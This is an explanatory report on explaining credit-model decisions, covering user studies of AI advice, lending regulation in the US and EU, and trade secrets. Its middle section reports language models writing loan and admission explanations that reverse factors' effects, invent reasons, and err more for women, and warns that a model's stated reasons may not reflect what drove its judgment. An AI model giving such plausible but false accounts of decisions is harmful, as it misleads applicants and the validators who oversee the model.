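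Participants may also have felt they understood more than the explanations support. All five inputs were outside their reasonable ranges in 48 percent of the forecasts with large errors, but also in 24 percent of the others. Only 4 percent of forecasts had large errors, so among 1,000 forecasts, about 19 with large errors and 230 without would show this pattern. An analyst who used the pattern to predict large errors would be wrong more than 90 percent of the time it appeared.

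### Following advice and learning from it

Explanations improve people's understanding more easily than their decisions or learning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured decisions and learning in 628 US crowdworkers. Participants read about a fictional person's fitness, goals and preferences, then chose the best of seven exercises for that person. They did five tasks alone, 14 with one of several kinds of help, and five more alone. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right in 10 of the 14 tasks.

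One group got no AI. Another got one-sided explanations, which listed the reasons for the AI's choice. The other three groups got contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with an alternative. The alternative was a random exercise for one group, the participant's own initial choice for another, and for the third, the choice a model predicted people would make, based on other crowdworkers' answers.

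| Type of help | Correct in the 14 tasks | Followed wrong advice | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | | 32% |
| One-sided | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive, random alternative | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Contrastive, participant's own choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |
| Contrastive, predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |

The last column adjusts for how well people did at the start. Contrastive explanations with a predicted choice beat one-sided ones by 8 percentage points, or 0.35 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). That is 0.4 more correct answers on a five-question test. Accuracy during the 14 tasks did not differ significantly between the two.

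It is less clear that the alternative has to be a good prediction. The advantage of a predicted alternative over a random one had a p-value of 0.09, perhaps because even a random exercise suited the fictional person in some way. The benefit also varied between people. With predicted alternatives, people who were more willing to weigh evidence against their own beliefs went on to score 52 percent, and the rest scored 42 percent.

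None of the explanations prevented overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. The AI raised accuracy overall, but when its advice was wrong, participants chose the right exercise 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people without AI on the same tasks. This gap measures the harm better than the 58 percent who followed wrong advice, because the AI's wrong suggestions were the mistakes people were most likely to make anyway.

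The averages also imply that participants were right about 73 percent of the time when the AI was right. They followed good advice only somewhat more often than bad advice, and would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice, since the AI alone scored 71 percent. The contrast could not help them when the AI was wrong, because the alternative was then an even worse choice.

Earlier studies had reduced overreliance by asking people to decide before they saw the AI's advice, but that did not work in this study. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own choice is especially persuasive, even when that choice was right. Participants who decided first also felt less competent and less in control than those who saw a predicted choice from the start.

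How people felt about the tool was a poor guide to its value. Enjoyment was slightly negatively correlated with learning (−0.09). A sense of connection to the AI, which included trust, was correlated with higher accuracy but also with following more wrong advice. A firm may not notice for years that its staff are losing skills. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case in which people's accounting skills eroded while they used software to manage fixed assets, and the loss became apparent only when the software was discontinued.

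### Which explanations people prefer

People tend to like contrastive explanations, though their preferences also depend on the situation. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, wrote explanations for predictions such as whether a child would get a childcare place. Users generally preferred the contrastive versions and valued them most when the prediction was unexpected. In a second study, users chose follow-up questions. Whatever their goal, they most often asked which changes would lead to a particular different prediction. The 17 smart-home users studied by Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, favoured simple causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem.

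Software that produces counterfactuals usually selects the one closest to the actual case. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people also prefer the closest one. Twenty crowdworkers saw 20 invented loan refusals, each with two sets of changes that would lead to approval. They chose the closer set in 63.81 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

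That percentage applies only to pairs in which the standard distance disagreed with a second distance, which used the researchers' own estimates of how hard each change would be. Closeness may do better on ordinary pairs. The researchers' estimates did much worse, matching only 36 percent of choices, because participants disagreed about what was hard. One participant, for example, would rather have moved from a private employer to the government than borrowed less.

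In a follow-up, Choudhury and colleagues interviewed 41 people twice, recruiting them partly through student mailing lists. They used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate weights for how hard each person found each kind of change. In the second interview, people chose the option closer by their own weights 80.2 percent of the time. Many also had firm limits. One would not consider any option that required a credit score above 780, and another could not realistically raise their income by more than 20 percent. Rounding the numbers made no difference.

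Personal weights and limits could change the advice to the refused loan applicant. With the original spreads, lowering utilisation to 10 was the closest option, at a distance of 1.6, while raising income to 100 had a distance of 3.0. If the applicant finds utilisation twice as hard to change, the first distance doubles to 3.2 and the income option becomes the closest. But if the applicant can't raise their income by more than 20 percent, to 48, the income option is impossible. A lender could learn both facts by asking. However, all these choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to carry out the change they picked.

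Other standard metrics are no better at predicting what people like. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues had 167 crowdworkers rate 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven metrics, including the number of changed inputs, the distance from the original case and the closeness to real cases. Across all 85, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. It measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to real cases of its predicted class than to cases of any other class. Its correlation of 0.31 means it accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in ratings.

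Several metrics had stronger correlations within the mushroom and obesity data, but mostly in opposite directions. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. However, 1 was the best rating on their scale and 4 the worst, so the results imply the opposite unless they reversed the scale before the analysis. Combining metrics did not help much. In the heart disease data, the best of 127 combinations explained a third of the variation in satisfaction, and picking the best of so many overstates the fit. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Weaker correlations may exist, but they would be of little use for choosing an explanation without asking people.

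### Letting a language model write the explanation

Many business readers prefer a written explanation to a bar chart, and a language model can write one from a table of SHAP values. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) cite research in which both lay readers and experts preferred such narratives and found them easier to understand, and then test whether the narratives are accurate.

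Five language models wrote narratives explaining 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. Each model received the person's details, typical values among accepted people, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the narratives correctly stated the direction of an input's effect, the order of the top inputs, and the inputs' values. The last column is an estimate of how many narratives reverse at least one of the three directions, assuming errors are independent.

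| Language model | Direction | Order | Values | Narratives with a reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% | 16% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% | 28% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% | 64% |

The two most expensive models were the most accurate, and newer models would probably do better. Even at a 4 percent error rate, though, a lender that sends 10,000 letters would give about 400 applicants a reason that gets the direction wrong.

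In 86 percent of the reversed directions, the narrative presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the German loan data, for example, the model sometimes treated a "critical" credit history or the lack of a checking account as favourable. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, presumably because both features sound like bad signs. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. These statements are particularly harmful in a report to a manager or validator, because a credit model that rewards a "critical" history may be faulty, and the narrative hides the fault by making the model look sensible.

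Explanations written by language models also included invented reasons. In a third of the student cases, the prediction was a fail even though all three top inputs pushed it towards a pass. Two of the language models then described strengths as risks, writing to students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". This was partly due to the prompt, which called for an explanation of a bad outcome but supplied only good signs. An analyst can avoid this by always including the inputs that pushed the prediction towards the actual decision.

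The explanations were less accurate for women than for men. GPT-4o mini treated one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases where it was an advantage. More women than men had that much experience, so the narratives gave the correct direction of the most important input's effect for 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men. Withholding the person's sex from the language model would not fix this, because the errors came from the experience values.

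Withholding applicants' race did help with another problem. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see race, it told 38 percent of non-white law school applicants, but only 12 percent of white ones, that race and gender had played no role. These disclaimers used up part of the word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 percent of the inputs outside the top three when race was visible and 28.0 percent when it was not.

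Software can catch many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one component extracts the order, direction and value of each input from the text and compares them with the SHAP table, and another writes instructions for correcting any mismatch. The extraction can also fail. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked their own version by hand and found it fully correct for 94 of 100 narratives.

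The claims a language model adds from its general knowledge can't be checked against the table. *How good is my story?* (2024) treats them as assumptions and looks for indirect ways to assess them. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote that experience "correlates with stability and commitment." This may be true of employees in general, but the SHAP values don't show that commitment had anything to do with the prediction.

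It is safer to leave the language model as little as possible to decide. Buçinca and colleagues had ordinary software work out which differences mattered, used GPT-4 to put them into words, and reviewed the explanations by hand. For a refusal letter, a lender could go further and have software insert each reason and its direction into fixed sentences.

### Why a model's stated reason is not a measurement

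Readers can check a narrative based on SHAP values against the values themselves. If a lender instead asks a language model to judge an application and then give its reasons, there are no such values to check the reasons against. The explanation is more text from the same model, and the factors it names may not have affected the judgment. It may be the explanation that usually accompanies such a decision in the training data.

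To measure the effect of a stated reason such as high utilisation, the analyst has to change it in the prompt and rerun the model, as with any other model. If the model's answers vary, this takes several runs. If the judgment stays the same, high utilisation was not decisive on its own, though it may have contributed.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) applies the same principle inside the model, using activation patching. This technique runs the model on an original input and a corrupted one. It then copies internal values from the original run into the corrupted run, one location at a time, and records how much each copy changes the probability of the output. Doing this for both the answer and the explanation shows which parts of the model drive each. If the parts differ, there is little reason to think the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

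### From crowdworkers to loan officers

None of these experiments followed loan officers deciding real applications. Professionals probably do over-rely on AI, since Buçinca and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts often rely on it much as other people do. People in firms are also likely to misread charts, because both crowdworkers and data scientists had trouble with explanation tools. The learning result is less certain to carry over to loan officers. Crowdworkers knew little about prescribing exercise, so a few facts could improve their choices, while an experienced officer may have less to learn from a sentence about utilisation. Which changes people prefer to make depends on their jobs and savings, so a lender should ask its own customers.

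A firm can run its own trial, and *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) has a useful design for one. Participants decide on eight practice loan requests and then eight more. The AI is sometimes wrong, and its confidence varies. Some participants get no AI, some get only its prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the others also get one of four kinds of explanation. The prediction-only group is needed to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. Buçinca and colleagues had no such group, so their experiment does not show whether any explanation is better than a recommendation alone. In the loan task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants first make their own judgment. A firm that records this judgment can count how often people later switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

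The trial needs enough cases in which the advice is wrong. Suppose officers follow wrong advice 58 percent of the time, and the firm hopes a new explanation will reduce this to 48 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the 5 percent significance level, the firm needs about 390 decisions in each group where the advice is wrong, and more if each officer makes several of them. A pilot with ten officers and a satisfaction survey can't show whether the explanation improves their decisions.

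## Giving reasons to customers, courts and supervisors

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, a US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant a statement of reasons, whether or not the reasons help the applicant. Regulation B sets out the details. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, quotes the key requirements. The statement must be specific and indicate the principal reasons, and the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

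The last requirement limits the choice of method. Shapley values with conditional draws can credit an input the model never uses, such as the debt collector's call in the earlier example. A letter that cited the call would name a factor the lender did not score, so independent draws are safer here.

According to the CFPB, the notices serve to prevent and expose discrimination, show people how to improve their credit, and let them correct a lender's mistakes. One short list of reasons can't do all of this well, because someone looking for a mistake needs to see the data the lender used, and someone trying to improve their credit needs to know which change would be enough.

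### From a score to a letter

The lender first has to decide whom to compare the applicant with. The table gives Shapley values for the refused applicant, who scored 580, against three comparison groups. The first is the reference applicant alone. The second is the four approved applicants from the section on contrastive explanations, who all scored 640 or slightly more. The third consists of those four and six refused applicants, the latter each with an income of 30, a utilisation of 60 and one missed payment.

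| Comparison | Average score | Income | Utilisation | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 650 | −10 | −25 | −35 |
| Four who just passed | 640.6 | −12.5 | −31.9 | −16.3 |
| The same four and six refused | 589.3 | +1 | −3.8 | −6.5 |

A letter that names one reason would cite missed payments in the first and third cases and utilisation in the second. Income is a minor reason in the first two cases and counts in the applicant's favour in the third, because most of that comparison group earn less. Including refused applicants in the group makes the problems they share look normal. A group of applicants who were narrowly approved suits a refusal letter best, since the applicant wants to know why they weren't approved. The lender should choose the comparison group before it sees the application.

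The lender then computes the attributions. If it wants income to be eligible as a reason, it should explain the score rather than the decision, because income received no share when the decision was divided among the inputs. Sampling error matters most at the cutoff between the reasons the letter includes and those it omits. In the second row, missed payments are less than four points ahead of income. If the letter has room for two reasons and the software estimates each value to within a few points, sampling error could determine which of these two appears in the letter.

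Real models have many overlapping inputs, so the lender has to group them. Suppose a larger lender's model scores an applicant 79 points below the comparison group.

| Input | Points | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past year | −22 | Payment record |
| Income | −18 | Income |
| Card utilisation | −13 | Card debt |
| Cards near their limit | −12 | Card debt |
| Total card balance | −11 | Card debt |
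| Age of newest account | −9 | Account age |
| Missed payments, earlier years | +6 | Payment record |

Recent missed payments come first until the inputs are grouped. Card debt then comes first at −36, followed by income at −18 and the payment record at −16. A letter with four ungrouped reasons would mention cards twice and leave out the new account, but four groups cover everything.

The payment record ranks third only because a clean record in earlier years offsets part of the recent trouble. If the lender counted only the negative amounts, the payment record would score −22 and move ahead of income. Either rule is defensible, but a lender that switches between them from case to case can choose the order it prefers.

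The lender can then rank the groups with simple arithmetic, but must decide how many to report. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is more precise about the number. It requires a lender that relies on a consumer report and a credit score to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four, in order of their effect. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because they explain only the score, which may be just one input to the lender's decision.

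Wording can undo all this work. The CFPB's circular gives three examples of reasons that are too broad.

| What the lender used | Too broad | More specific |
|---|---|---|
| References from banks only | Insufficient credit references | Insufficient bank references |
| The applicant's profession | Insufficient projected income | The profession |
| Where a cardholder shops | Purchasing history | The type of shop, its location or the goods |

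The first example comes from Regulation B, and the other two were the bureau's view of what would probably fall short. These examples limit how broadly a lender can group its inputs. "Card debt" probably tells the applicant enough, but "credit history" could cover six of the seven inputs in the table. The lender has to name the factor even if its connection to repayment would puzzle the applicant, but doesn't have to explain that connection. Lenders also can't just tick the closest reason on the sample form.

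Finally, the lender should check the reasons against the decision, for example by setting the inputs named in the letter to their comparison values and running the model again. Using the reference applicant's values gives the following results.

| Reasons in the letter | Score with those inputs reset | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 620 | Refused |
| Missed payments and income | 630 | Refused |
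| Utilisation and income | 620 | Refused |
| Missed payments and utilisation | 640 | Approved |

Only the last letter gives reasons that together account for the refusal. This standard is stricter than the regulation's wording, which requires principal reasons rather than sufficient ones, but it identifies letters that list too few reasons.

The lender also has to check that the model made the decision. If the lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy regardless of score, the bankruptcy is the reason, and even an accurate ranking of score deductions would not explain the refusal. The lender should store the applicant's inputs, the model version, the comparison group and the random seed with each letter to make later checks possible.

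### Withdrawn guidance and the rules that remain

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their models are too complicated for them to identify those reasons. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that the bureau would not accept opaque technology as an excuse. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it also would not accept a generic statement that an applicant had failed to meet the lender's proprietary standards.

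The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on the bureau's website. The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that the bureau's reasons included that guidance is not binding and that the bureau was cutting back its enforcement to avoid overlap with other regulators.

Lenders still have to give reasons, because the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements of their own. The passages they quoted from the Act, Regulation B and its official commentary did not depend on them. Only the bureau's reading of those passages lapsed, including its examples about professions and shopping. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough for a refusal based on someone's profession. It would be harder to argue that a complicated model excuses a lender from giving reasons,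 because the quoted requirements contain no exception for complexity.

The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, lists the rule on refusal notices (§ 1002.9) among the parts the bureau left unchanged. The main change concerns discrimination. Under the amended regulation, a neutral practice that hurts one group more than another violates the Act only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court to have the amendments struck down.

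A test might show that a model relies on postcode and that this lowers the scores of one ethnic group. Under the earlier regulation, that finding could support a claim unless the lender had a good business reason and no less harmful alternative. Under the new one, the claimant also needs evidence of intent, which no attribution can supply. The test is still useful for mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act and some state laws allow claims based on effects.

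State attorneys general and bank regulators enforce federal consumer finance laws alongside the CFPB, and some of these laws let individuals sue. Regulators were still paying attention to refusals in November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, according to the same article, the lender must name the company that supplied it. The lender therefore needs to know where each input came from as well as how many points it took off the score.

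Lenders also make automated decisions about existing customers. Regulation B counts closing an account or worsening its terms as an adverse action, unless the change affects substantially all accounts of that class, so a lender that cuts a customer's card limit must give the customer reasons too. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado's new rules on automated decisions also cover loan servicing and debt collection, and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

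### What bank supervisors want to know

A supervisor cares less about one refused applicant than about whether the bank understands its model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, introduced the April 2026 guidance on validation described in the opening section. Under that guidance, which replaced a 2011 text, using a model effectively depends on clearly understanding its limitations, and validation should identify those limitations and any errors.

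A validator can examine the theory behind a traditional model. The guidance says this may not be practical for every model and suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. It doesn't specify which measures, so a bank has to justify its own choice. A SHAP chart for one customer would be weak evidence because it describes only that case. The bank could answer the supervisor's question more directly with importance scores, tests of whether the model relies on each input, and a comparison with a simple model.

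Banks often buy models from vendors that keep the code, data or methods secret. The principles still apply to these models, so banks need to know what access each explanation method requires. If a bank can run the vendor's model on its own test cases, it can compute permutation importance, AICO's masking test and Shapley values, and search for counterfactuals. LOCO requires retraining the model, and slope-based tests usually require access to the network's internals. A bank that wants to use these methods has to negotiate for retraining or internal access before it signs the contract.

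The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a points table that a lender drew up by hand may not count as a model.

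Generative and agentic AI are also outside its scope, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. A bank that uses a language model to judge applications or write refusal letters must decide on suitable controls under its own risk management. The exclusion does not affect the customer's right to reasons, which comes from a different law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. PYMNTS reported that by November the agency was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

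### The right to an explanation in the EU

The leading European case began when an Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this decision asked the EU's highest court what the company must provide.

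According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.

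The loan formula, for example, fits on one line, and an applicant who received it could in principle work out everything else. But most applicants would not know that the last term makes a missed payment count more heavily against them at high utilisation, or that paying down the cards would help more than waiting for the missed payment to drop off the file. A few recalculated scores would convey this better than the formula.

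The court did not require counterfactuals. Its wording also seems to cover more than the smallest change that would reverse a decision, since "the extent to which a variation" in the data matters could include changes that would not reverse it. For example, it would be useful to tell the refused applicant that a clean record would have raised the score to 620, still 20 points too low.

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and concerns automated decisions. The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person takes part, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the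 decision. The decision must rely on a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept 2 August 2026 as the general start date for the Act but postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not among the exceptions in the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that until December 2027 no credit model counts as high-risk and nobody can use the Article 86 right against it. The GDPR right is available in the meantime.

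### Which explanation each rule calls for

The rules differ in who must explain, to whom and in what form.

| Rule | Who explains | What they must explain | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The lender | The specific principal reasons for the decision | Attributions to inputs the model uses, checked against the decision |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Anyone who relies on a credit score in a report | The factors that lowered the score, in order | Ranked attributions of the score |
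| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company that controls the data | Which data it used, and how | A plain description, with recalculated results |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An account of how the output and human judgment led to the decision |
| SR 26-2 | The bank, without a binding duty | The model's soundness and limitations | Importance scores, significance tests and comparison models |

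A US letter to the refused applicant could consist of two sentences, one about using 50 percent of the available credit and one about the missed payment. A reply under the GDPR would also mention income, because the lender used it, and could add that using only 10 percent of the available credit would have led to approval. If a loan officer had reviewed the case, a reply under Article 86 would explain whether the officer could overrule the score and what else the officer considered. A supervisor would want to know how the model treats thousands of applicants, so none of these replies would be enough.

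A lender that operates in both places can compute most of this once, but it shouldn't send the same text everywhere. Rules that call for principal reasons favour short explanations, and an applicant who gets only the US letter can't tell that removing the missed payment alone would not have changed the decision. The passages quoted from Regulation B don't prevent a lender from adding a sentence about what would have changed it.

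The credit-scoring company and the lender may also each have only part of the explanation. In the Austrian case, the phone operator refused the customer, but Dun & Bradstreet calculated the credit assessment. The operator could not have explained how the assessment used the customer's data, and Dun & Bradstreet might not have known the operator's cut-off. Firms that buy scores should arrange in advance to receive the factors behind each score.

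### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies often object that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice requires a company that relies on a trade secret to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't impose a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In the US, a letter that cites only "proprietary criteria" is unlikely to meet the requirement to give specific reasons, even without the 2022 circular.

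Exact counterfactuals reveal far more about a model than a list of ranked reasons, which shows little beyond which inputs matter. Someone who knew the general shape of the loan formula, but none of its numbers, could work out the lender's entire approval rule from the four changes that would each have brought the refused applicant to exactly 640.

In the two cases without a missed payment, income is 40 thousand with utilisation at 30 points, and 60 thousand with utilisation at 50. The 20 extra points of utilisation cancel the 20 thousand of extra income, and approval requires income in thousands to exceed utilisation by at least 10. The two cases with a missed payment give the stricter rule in the same way. Income is 40 thousand with utilisation at 10, and 100 thousand with utilisation at 50, so each extra point of utilisation requires another 1.5 thousand of income.

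Copying a commercial model with hundreds of inputs and many interactions would take far more answers. To protect its formula while still giving reasons, a lender can also round its figures or suggest only one or two changes to each applicant. The lender must round in the applicant's favour, so that anyone who follows the advice passes.

Gaming is a different problem because a single customer can do it without knowing much about the model. The risk is highest for inputs that indicate repayment without affecting it. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer who learns this can pay cash there without changing their finances or habits. More specific reasons make gaming easier, but a vague one such as "purchasing history" gives the customer no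 way to dispute it.

Utilisation has a milder form of the same weakness, because a higher card limit lowers it without reducing any debt. If the model scores utilisation, a lender that writes "you owe too much on your cards" to steer the applicant towards paying off debt misdescribes the factor it used. A more honest way to discourage gaming is to change the model, for example by replacing utilisation with card debt as a share of income, and then give that as the reason.
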